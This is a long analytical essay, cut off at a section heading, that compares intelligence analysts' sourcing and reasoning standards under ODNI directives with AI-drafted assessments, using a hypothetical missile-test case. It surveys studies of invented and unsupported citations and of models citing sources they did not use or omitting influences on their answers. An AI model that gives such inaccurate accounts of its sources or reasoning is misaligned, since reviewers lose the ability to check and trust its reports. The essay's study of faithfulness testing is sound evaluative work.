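# Sourcing, Stated Reasoning and Questioning: Can AI Explanations Do What Intelligence Analysts' Accounts Do?

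## Intelligence analysis, its standards, and the AI systems that now draft it

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning collected information, much of it secret and some of it wrong, into judgments that officials can act on. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published under a pen name, Martin describes this as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot observe events themselves. For example, a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile base, so the service photographs it from orbit, intercepts calls and recruits people with access, and analysts work out what the results mean.

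The official usually receives an analytic product, a written assessment that the agency reviews before sending it to outside readers. It centers on one or more judgments, which are conclusions that go further than any single source.

Suppose an analyst writes that Country A, which stopped testing missiles two years ago, will likely resume tests within three months. The analyst has a satellite report describing fuel trucks and new construction at the old test site, an intercepted call in which one officer tells another that the launch crew's leave is cancelled, and a press article in which an unnamed official hints that the pause is over. A supervisor must decide this week whether to release the assessment.

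The supervisor cannot yet check whether the judgment is true, because the three months have not passed. Even afterward, the outcome will be weak evidence of how good the analysis was. "Likely" in US usage means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and forecasts made at 70 percent should fail three times in ten, so careful work may be followed by no launch and a lucky guess may be followed by one. The forecast may also fail because it was useful, if Washington reads it and warns Country A, and Country A holds off. Other judgments concern the present or the past, such as whether a leader has already given an order, and a foreign government may hide the answer for decades.

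Reviewers therefore examine what is available now: which sources the author used, how good they are, how confident the author is, how the argument works, and what the author says when questioned. Each of these is an account of the judgment, which the author supplies in addition to the judgment itself, to show why anyone should accept it.

### Where the US standards came from

The United States turned this habit of review into formal rules after two failures. It failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. Then, in October 2002, US agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons. Searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

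*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government analyst during a fellowship at Harvard, traces the standards to these events. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political influence, drawn from all available sources and consistent with proper "analytic tradecraft", the profession's working methods. McMahon attributes the act to the findings of both the commission on September 11 and the commission on weapons of mass destruction. The weapons commission reported only in March 2005, some months after the act passed, so it must have influenced the rules that followed rather than the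 act itself.

Those rules are Intelligence Community Directive 203. The first version dates from June 21, 2007, as FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* recorded at the time. Its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is still the basic text. Later amendments made yearly training compulsory and gave more independence to the analytic ombuds, an official to whom analysts can bring complaints of bias or political pressure.

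Directive 203 has five general standards. Four repeat the aims of the 2004 act: objectivity, independence from politics, timeliness and the use of all available sources. The fifth is that products apply nine tradecraft standards, which in plain words tell analysts to:

1. Identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe how good they are.
2. State how uncertain the major judgments are, and why.
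3. Keep apart what the sources reported, what the analyst assumed and what the analyst concluded.
4. Weigh other plausible explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including what the findings imply.
6. Argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge significant evidence on either side.
7. Explain whether a judgment is new, unchanged or different from the last one.
8. Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, without dodging hard calls.
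9. Use maps, tables and pictures where they inform better than prose.

The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes the placement of relevance to the decision-maker, which comes fifth of the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. Sherman Kent, the historian who did much to found the profession at the CIA, treated usefulness as a key test of an assessment. But the criticism concerns emphasis, and the article too supports reaffirming the standards while modernizing them.

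Every product "shall" be consistent with the nine standards, in a manner that suits its purpose, sources, deadline and readers. But almost every instruction within the standards uses the word "should". "Must" imposes a duty only in the rules about how to word likelihood (how probable the event is) and analytic confidence (how solid the basis for the judgment is). A companion rule, Directive 206, governs citations.

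| Account | What the directives require |
|---|---|
| Source reference citation (a numbered endnote) | Required by Directive 206 where a product quotes a source or a judgment depends on one |
| Source descriptor (what makes one source more or less believable) | Products "should" use them |
| Source summary statement (all the sources weighed together) | "Strongly encouraged" |
| Likelihood and confidence | Products "should" indicate and explain both; fixed rules govern the wording |
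| Assumptions | Products "should" state those on which the argument hangs or which bridge key gaps |
| Alternatives, and signs that would alter the judgment | Products "should" identify them, the signs in some cases only "as appropriate" |
| Change from earlier judgments | Products "should" explain it |
| Answers to questions before a board | No general requirement in Directive 203 |

The last row needs explanation. ODNI requires each agency to run a program that evaluates its products against the standards. ODNI also runs a wider program, which selects subjects or regions each year and reports its findings to Congress. Both programs evaluate documents. Some products, including national estimates, go before a board of senior officials, but this is not a general rule. A short item for a daily publication may go out after only an editor and a few colleagues have read it.

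Two features of Directive 203 bear on what an AI system can do. First, its standards are concerned with support, and even the eighth, on accuracy, is only a partial exception. It tells analysts to apply expertise and logic to the information they have and to write clearly enough that somebody can assess accuracy later, "when all necessary information is available". At the time of review, therefore, reviewers can apply the accuracy standard only by judging support and clarity. Second, a well-supported judgment can still be false. McMahon cites with approval the analyst Welton Chang's distinction between keeping to the standards and performing well.

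The other feature is that Directive 203 mostly concerns whether an analyst's stated reasons are good, and seldom whether they are the reasons that led the analyst to the judgment. Under the sixth standard, relevant information and "coherent reasoning" should support each judgment. An analyst could meet that standard with an excellent argument composed after reaching the judgment. The seventh standard comes closest to requiring the real history, since under it a product should make clear how new information or different reasoning "led to" its judgments. The general standard of objectivity helps a little, because it requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, but others can't easily check whether they are.

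### What an account is for

An account of a judgment can do four jobs, and the Country A case shows how they differ.

Sourcing can let a reader check a claim. With an endnote to the satellite report, the supervisor can open the report and see whether it mentions fuel trucks or only "vehicles". This requires that the source exists, that the reader can get access to it, and that it contains what the analyst took from it. It does not matter who wrote the endnote or what they had in mind.

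An account can expose weak support. For example, the descriptor for the press article might show that its unnamed official serves in the same command as the officer on the intercepted call. The two may then be passing on the same rumor, and what looked like three independent sources is closer to two. The account might also show that the satellite pictures are seven weeks old. An account is most useful for exposing weak support when it makes the product look worse, which is also when an author has the least incentive to write it fully.

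An analyst's account can show what would change the judgment. The analyst has assumed that Country A prepares for a launch as it did two years ago. If that is wrong, the trucks may be weak evidence of a launch, since the crew could be there for an engine test on the ground. A notice closing part of the sea to shipping would raise the probability of a launch, and the departure of the trucks would lower it. A reader who knows these things can update the judgment without going back to the analyst.

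Finally, an account can establish who is responsible for a judgment. Somebody has put forward the sources and the degree of confidence, so if the judgment goes badly wrong, there is a person to question, retrain or overrule. McMahon holds that the human analyst must remain that person whatever tools are adopted. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive on AI in the US agencies, likewise leaves staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI.

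The jobs have different requirements. Checking requires only accurate pointers, but showing what would change the judgment requires the account to reflect the author's actual reasoning. If the analyst settled the matter on a hunch about Country A's president and found the intercepted call afterward, the product would imply that the judgment would weaken if the call proved to be a hoax, when the analyst would not change it. Such an account lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. A human account can lack it as easily as a machine's can. Responsibility requires a party who can bear consequences. An account might therefore do one of these jobs well and another not at all, so there is no single answer to whether AI explanations "work".

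Human accounts are also limited by how little of them readers see. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document". The article attributes this compression to the scale of the work and proposes that analysts use well-designed AI tools to record every step, so that the reader receives a searchable, auditable log instead of a summary. Such a log would clearly help with checking, and it would probably expose weak support more often than a polished text does. It would help with the third job only to the extent that the recorded steps are the ones that produced the judgment, and a log's length is not evidence that they are.

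### Language models and the text they produce

The AI systems now entering this work are mostly language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. Given some text, a model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training pushes the model toward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. A model that has learned from thousands of assessments can write "we judge with moderate confidence" in the right place, but this doesn't show that the phrase corresponds to anything, as it should when an analyst writes it.

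A model on its own can draw only on what it learned in training, which excludes this morning's satellite report. A retrieval system supplies such material by searching a store of documents for passages that match the question and giving them to the model along with the question. The model then generates its answer from the combined text, and many systems also add citations to the passages. For Country A, a retrieval system might fetch the three sources and produce a paragraph with three endnotes. Engineers can log which passages the model received, but this does not show that the answer depended on them, since the model could perhaps have produced the same sentence from old news stories in its training data.

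Many current models also write out steps before they answer. These steps are called stated reasoning, or often a chain of thought. They may begin with the trucks, go on to the cancelled leave, then raise the engine test as an alternative and dismiss it. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes what comes next, and models often do better on hard problems when they write out steps. But producing each word also involves a great many internal numerical operations that never appear as text, so stated reasoning can contribute to an answer and still leave out something that decided it.

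The best-known fault of these systems is hallucination, in which a model states as fact something that is false or has no source. Training rewards text that fits, and an invented reference can fit very well. Asked for more support on Country A, a model might invent a fourth source, an embassy cable with a plausible number and date. Retrieval makes this less likely by giving the model real text to draw on, but does not rule it out. Whole arguments can also be fluent and wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models produce many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" in an authoritative tone, and that analysts who share them may spread an illusion of understanding. This is a problem for a review system that relies on coherent argument and well-formed citations, because those are the qualities a model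 produces most easily.

As McMahon points out, Directive 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. Its first standard does cover "methodologies", which is broad enough to include a note on what an AI tool contributed. McMahon sees a practical limit to such notes, because agencies already use machine learning to sort and organize their data, and an analyst may not know where AI has affected the material behind a finding.

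McMahon also worked out what a generative tool would have to do to satisfy just the third and fourth standards, using a surveillance report on a suspected spy. According to the report, the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarizes this as "drove evasively" mixes a judgment with the facts. To meet the third standard, it would have to give the observations, mark which words come from the report, and only then suggest counter-surveillance, citing a source that describes what counter-surveillance looks like. If a second report established that someone else was driving, the tool's conclusion would have to change. To meet the fourth standard, it would have to offer a plausible alternative and explain why that alternative is weaker. McMahon thought tools might well manage all this, and offered the criteria for a future experiment.

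The list is sensible, and most of it concerns how the output looks on the page. The requirement that conclusions change when the evidence changes is different, because a reviewer can test it only by changing the evidence and running the tool again. The same test is hard to run on a human analyst, who remembers the first answer.

### How far AI has entered the work

US agencies used language models well before they let the models write reports. According to McMahon, the CIA's open-source branch launched a chatbot for its analysts in 2023. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that summarizes public material and answers analysts' questions about it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the CIA had generative tools running on its top-secret systems by April 2025.

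The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, went further, and did so earlier. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, disclosed that the agency was circulating products that no person had worked on, each inside a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* adds that the label shows whether a machine read the image or distributed the result, and that software generates the label too. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to have this information so that they could ask further questions, but the label does not establish who would answer them.

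On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech in Washington that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. He said they will not "do the thinking for our analysts", but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under the plan for the coworkers, AI on the same platforms would help both to write a judgment and to review it against Directive 203.

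Accounts differ on how much humans contributed to that first report. Semafor's headline was *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". Defense One, which had a reporter at the event, wrote only that the agency used AI to generate it. The weaker wordings come from the host and from a reporter who was there, so it seems safest to conclude that AI produced the text and that the extent of human editing is not public.

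The published accounts also do not establish what kind of report this was. Inside the CIA, an "intelligence report" can mean a write-up of what a source said, with no analyst's judgment in it. The report was not a first for the US government either, given what NGA was already sending out.

Adoption has not slowed since. According to Semafor, Ellis set a two-year deadline for putting AI coworkers on every analytic platform. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, from June 30, 2026, CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and of nearly 400 technology purchases in six months. The new purchasing system is meant to complete most purchases within half a year, while the old one often took three years or more. Ratcliffe also insisted that good intelligence requires good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to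 follow". A presidential memo on AI for defense and national security agencies, issued earlier in 2026, urges quick adoption from a variety of suppliers but does not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026). By September 8, the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models and expected to find more uses for the models as it paired them with real-world data, according to MeriTalk's coverage of Ellis's remarks at a cybersecurity conference that day.

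## Source citations: existence, support and actual use

If an AI coworker drafts the assessment of Country A, its endnotes are subject to the same rules as an analyst's. Those rules are in ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which took its present form in 2015. The directive applies to the types of product that agencies nominate for a central list, and it makes no exception for text written by software.

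### What Directive 206 requires

An author must add a source reference citation wherever the text names a source or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one. These aspects include judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels. The sentence saying that Country A will likely resume tests therefore needs an endnote for each source it depends on, and a statement of moderate confidence may need its own endnotes.

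Each endnote gives the source's originator, title and date, a page number if there is one, and an identifier precise enough for a reader to find the source. It also gives the classification of the endnote, the extracted information and the whole source, and a source descriptor unless the main text already has one. If a reader who opened the source would not see why it matters, the author must explain its relevance in the text.

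An endnote should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. If the analyst first learned about the fuel trucks from a morning summary, the endnote should still cite the satellite report, because each retelling could change "vehicles" to "fuel trucks", and two summaries of one report can look like two separate reports.

The agency must keep a record of sources that do not last, such as an editable web page, a phone call or a chat transcript, for at least a year. For a product with a stated time horizon, such as a national estimate, it must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. In December 2024 ODNI issued a companion standard for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported.

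Agencies remove the sourcing from any version they release to the public, so public readers have no endnotes to check and must rely on readers who had them. Versions at a lower classification should keep the sourcing, modified if necessary. Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, also requires the facts, judgments and confidence levels in these lower-classification versions to match those in the original.

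The most demanding requirement in these rules is that a judgment "depends" on its source. This means that the judgment would be weaker without the source, or nobody would have made it. A newspaper that predicts a missile test agrees with the Country A judgment, as does a blog that copied the newspaper, but the judgment may not depend on either. Directive 206 has a separate, optional note, the appended reference citation, for background material that does not "expressly affect or support" the analysis. Authors may put such material in an ordinary endnote only if the text names it, and they may not add appended references merely to show how widely they searched.

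ODNI's *Source Citations*, the technical specification for encoding endnotes, gives two uses for them: tracing collected information to judgments, and letting collectors analyze how often their reporting is used so that agencies can manage resources better. If a drafting tool cites an intercept that made no difference to a judgment, the office that collected it gets credit for a judgment it did not help produce.

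A reviewer can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the judgment rested on it. Looking up an identifier shows within seconds whether the source exists. Checking whether it supports the sentence takes longer because someone has to read it. The text alone cannot show whether the judgment rested on the source, because a sentence drawn from a source can be identical to one that merely agrees with it.

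### Sources that do not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge sanctioned a New York attorney who had filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites the case as one of several incidents with real consequences.

Scientific papers have since had the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented citation, most of them published in 2025, at three conferences in computational linguistics, where researchers work on language models. At a computing education conference,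 verified cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which still describes such references as relatively rare.

An invented reference can contain real details. One case in *Testing Our Foundations* had the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes Ansari's analysis of 100 invented references in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About two thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 had errors in several bibliographic fields. A hurried reader who recognizes a title or a name could easily accept an invented reference.

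These counts include only the bad references that authors did not remove. To learn how often the tools produce bad references, Rao and colleagues tested web links cited by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no old copy, they classed the address as invented. Between 3 and 13 percent of links were classed as invented, depending on the model. The two deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long cited report, had a higher combined rate (10.7 percent) than the eight simpler systems (4.8 percent). But the rate was 3.5 percent for OpenAI's agent and 13.3 percent for Google's, so the design of the particular system seems to matter more than its type. The archive is incomplete, so a few real pages were probably classed as invented.

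Most of those models are now old, and a newer test with fixed identifiers gives a much lower figure. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,863 citations by biomedical agents, in which only 0.7 percent had invented identifiers. The exception was GLM-5.1, which had about 15 percent of its citations fail, mostly because it supplied clinical trial numbers from its training instead of looking them up. The audit's first pass overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold because it counted temporary database refusals as missing records. Similarly, agency software that treats "access denied" as "does not exist" would flag real reports that the reviewer has no clearance to open.

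With that precaution, whether a source exists should be the easiest of the three questions for an intelligence agency to answer. Directive 206 requires an unambiguous identifier, and most of the cited reports are in government systems. If the model invents an embassy cable about Country A, a lookup should expose it before any human reads the draft.

### Real sources that do not support the sentence

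In the same *OpenBioRQ* audit, 15.9 percent of the citations to real papers did not support the claim. This was more than twenty times the rate of invented citations, and checking only whether the cited papers existed would have caught none of these errors.

Wu and colleagues (2025) had already found this problem in medical answers when they built an automatic check called SourceCheckup and applied it to seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that 50 to 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by the sources cited, and that about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support even with web search. The figures for responses are so high partly because a single unsupported statement means the whole response is not fully supported.

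In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a test in which journalists judged AI assistants' answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs. According to DW, the journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that they found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. The sourcing figure includes missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it covers more than failures of support. heise's *European Broadcasting Union* adds that three of the assistants made up plausible links, and that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from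 51 to 37 percent since an earlier BBC study. That comparison must cover only some of the answers, since the overall figure was 45 percent.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) most clearly separate a citation's appearance from its content. They had 14 models write cited reports on research questions, extracted each cited claim with ordinary software, fetched the cited page, and asked an AI judge whether the page supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, over 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Readers therefore can't assume that a working link to a relevant page supports the claim.

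Onweller and colleagues also raised the models' limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained as good as before. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages. This is awkward for intelligence work because Directive 203 values the use of all available sources.

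Their method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation stood at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that may have been the model's own inferences. Uncertain judgments also counted as failures. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, which is not many for a test of this size. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the gap between working links and supported claims is too wide for these choices to explain all of it.

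Some of the shortfall arises because models have the evidence but cite it poorly. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports a test in which models attached word-for-word quotes to clinical claims. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully established 37.1 percent of its claims. When an AI judge searched the sections the model had read, it found enough further evidence to raise the figure to 85.1 percent. A reviewer sees an endnote that does not establish the sentence whether the evidence was missing or poorly cited, but better quotes would have fixed most of the failures in this test.

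Errors also enter as information passes from one part of a system to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open deep-research systems, each of which divides the work among several AI agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copied snippets from single documents made errors in 3.8 percent of sampled sentences, while the component that summarized all the results of a search made errors in 62 percent. The agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in it. Roughly 31 percent of that agent's errors were claims its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation errors. The paper's automatic method matched human labels on 76 percent of a small sample, so these figures are approximate.

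Hirsch and colleagues then told the assembling agent to avoid uncited information and gave it raw source passages instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall, the share of claims supported by their citations, rose by 5 percent. Giving the agent raw passages applies Directive 206's preference for the most original source to the AI system's internal process.

That preference also matters outside the model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that a detection tool classed about 16 percent of the unique sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but an AI-generated page can exist and support the sentence that cites it while only repeating another page. If a drafting tool found three such pages about Country A's missile site, all three might be based on the same press article.

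A subtler fault is to overstate what a real source contains. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports that three current models wrongly described 18 to 24 percent of one class of cited papers as near matches to a research question. The equivalent for Country A would be writing that an official "confirmed" the end of the pause, with an endnote to an article in which the official only hinted at it.

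### How small error rates add up

Suppose each endnote has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 endnotes in a product are sound is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. At the 15.9 percent error rate from *OpenBioRQ*, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all 30 are sound, each endnote's error rate would have to be below 0.2 percent.

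Deep-research agents make this problem worse because they cite so many sources. Rao and colleagues counted about 41 links per question from OpenAI's agent and 113 from Google's. At the rates they measured, the average answer would contain one or two invented links from OpenAI's agent and about 15 from Google's.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In the computing education study, one paper contained seven of the 30 invented references. When errors cluster like this, more products are free of them than the formula implies, but each product that has errors tends to have more of them.

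Spot checks help less than one might expect. If two of 30 endnotes are wrong and a reviewer opens five at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 31 percent. The same arithmetic applies to an analyst's endnotes. A reviewer would do better to begin with the endnotes under the main judgment, where an error would do the most harm.

### Citations attached after the answer

A cited source can exist and support a sentence without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, produces "Berlin" from its training alone, and then cites a retrieved document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, and the output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.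 They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Others produce the answer and citations together, which leaves open whether the model used the documents it cites. Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this second kind, built on Cohere's Command R+. They took short phrases from its cited answers, added each phrase to the end of another document, and ran the model again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text is not evidence for a claim. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if that document was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had cited it before for something else.

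Those figures come from one model and documents altered to provoke the fault, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. But they suggest that the model selected its citations by matching words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found something similar inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and watched whether the model began a citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the main drivers. They conclude that a model can produce the citation by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This is one small model on simple factual questions,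 and larger models may well work differently.

In the Country A case, a model may have learned from old news stories that crews fuel missiles from trucks at the test site. Based on those stories, it could write that fuel trucks are at the site, and cite the new satellite report because the report names the same place. The supervisor opens the report, sees trucks and is satisfied. If the satellite report later turns out to show another site, the product implies that the sentence should be removed, but the model would have written it without the report.

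### Removing or altering a source

A reviewer can rerun the model on changed sources in two ways. In the removal test, the reviewer removes one source, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the answer changes. In the alteration test, the reviewer keeps the source but replaces one fact in it with a false one, then checks which version the model repeats.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six open models by alteration. They replaced a date or number throughout the retrieved passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. In one case, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire from 1866, but the model wrote 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages for it. Across the six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims they could test came from training rather than from the passages. In the four models that cited regularly,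 these claims carried citations about as often as claims that came from the passages.

The result depends on how large the change is. For one model, the rate was 4.6 percent when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 percent when they moved them by more than a century. The smaller changes give the fairer measure, because rejecting an absurd date is sensible. The largest model in the test often reported the planted value and added that it looked wrong, which is what a reviewer would want from an analyst. All six models are small by current standards, and the test covers only numbers and dates.

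In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used removal to test models, including much newer ones. They counted a piece of information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when it was present, but at most once in four runs when it was removed. They also asked each model to name whatever its answer had depended on. When a user's suggestion had been influential, nine of eleven frontier models named it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 10 percent and GPT-6.1-sol in 17 percent. GPT-5.5 named it in 55 percent, but also named the suggestion in 23 percent of the cases where it had made no difference.

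The tests of frontier models mainly used user suggestions on short factual questions, so the rates may not carry over to documents in a long assessment. But they do suggest that endnotes can leave out something that influenced the draft. If an analyst types "I think they'll test this spring" into the drafting tool, that remark may influence the draft more than the satellite report does, but only the report will get an endnote.

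Suppose reviewers run the tool 20 times on Country A under each condition below and average its estimates of how likely a test is within three months. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Sources given to the tool | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| All three | 70% |
| Without the satellite report | 48% |
| Without the intercepted call | 68% |
| Without the press article | 70% |
| Without the call and the article | 56% |
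| None | 40% |

The judgment depends on the satellite report, since without it the estimate drops below 55 percent, where "likely" begins. The call and the article carry the same rumor, and either one is enough to convey it, so removing just one has little or no effect, while removing both lowers the estimate by 14 points. A reviewer who only removed sources one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The last row shows how much of the estimate the tool would produce without sources, from its training and the wording of the question.

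In this case, altering a source can catch what removing it misses. The reviewers could edit the call so that the officer says the crew's leave is approved. The call would then conflict with the article, and a tool that uses the call should lower its estimate or mention the conflict. If the draft still says the leave is cancelled, its endnote to the call is worthless. The reviewers could also change the satellite report to put the trucks at a different site. A draft that still puts them at the original site has probably taken the location from old news coverage.

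Neither test reveals everything that went on inside the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that a source can reinforce an answer without changing it, in which case removing the source will show no effect. The tests also require the original documents, the exact instructions and the same version of the model. Directive 206's retention rule covers only the sources, so an agency that wanted to repeat the test a year later would also need to keep the instructions and the model version.

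### Whether human analysts cite after the fact

Analysts certainly add endnotes late, and Directive 206 allows it. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with endnotes within 30 days. This is harmless if the analyst had the sources all along, but worrying if the analyst reached a conclusion on a hunch and found an intercepted call to cite afterward. Nobody appears to have published a measure of how often analysts do this, and the resulting endnotes would look like any others.

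The preference for the most original source even encourages a mild form of it. The analyst who learned about the trucks from a morning summary has to find the satellite report and cite that instead, perhaps after forming a view. The endnote is then an inaccurate record of what persuaded the analyst, but it is still the better endnote because a reader can check it. This suggests that "depends" in Directive 206 refers more to the argument than to how the analyst reached the judgment. On this reading, the judgment depends on the satellite report if the analyst would have to weaken the judgment after finding the report false.

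On this reading, late citation is acceptable from a human or a machine as long as the judgment would change if the source failed. Reviewers can test this in a model by running it again without the source. Analysts remember their first answer, so an agency would have to give one analyst the file with the intercepted call and another the file without it, and other differences between the two analysts could also affect their judgments. A model's use of a source is therefore easier to test than an analyst's, though few readers of a finished product will be able to test it.

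### What retrieval and automatic checkers solve

The problem may be easing, because models now search before they write and software can check what they cite. *MagTrace* (2026) compares a model's answers to questions about magnetic materials with and without search. A combined score for whether cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim rose from 0.425 without search to 0.812 with a single search and 0.867 with a fuller search agent. The share of readable abstracts that contradicted the claim fell from 17 percent to 5 percent with the single search and 7 percent with the agent. Retrieval thus helps a good deal with existence and support. It also makes it possible for a model to use the papers it cites, but does not establish that the model did so.

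Link checkers test only whether a cited source exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address, and dead links fell to under 1 percent of citations. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Between 10 and 20 percent of links remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block software.

Support checkers, which compare a sentence with its cited source, are useful but unreliable. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports 0.71 accuracy for a semi-automatic checker on eight papers, measured against one person's labels, and the checker could not retrieve about 42 percent of cited works. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, models that checked their own claims of a near match rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of 12 correct ones. An agency's checker would also have trouble retrieving sources, because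 it would need permission to open every cited report.

None of this shows whether the model actually used the source it cites. Abbas and colleagues tried four support checkers on claims whose origin they knew, and the checkers did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from training. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model that answers from training picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their experiment is not quite a fair demonstration, since the passages had been altered and no longer agreed with the answers from training, which a good checker should have detected. But in ordinary use the source and the training usually do agree, and then a support checker has no mismatch to detect.

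A model can perhaps learn to report which sources its answer depends on. Zhou and colleagues trained small open models on the results of removal tests, and the models' accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where guessing scores 0.50. They still advise running the model again without each source when the stakes are high. For a product with 30 sources, at four runs per removal, it would take 120 runs to test each source alone and another 1,740 to test all the pairs. An agency would probably have to reserve the full test for the few endnotes that the main judgment depends on.

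## Descriptions of how good a source is

A reviewer can confirm that the intercepted call exists, that the officer on it mentioned cancelled leave, and that the draft changes when the call is removed, but still not know whether the officer was in a position to know. The endnote can't show that, so the reader depends on the source descriptor.

### What the rules ask for

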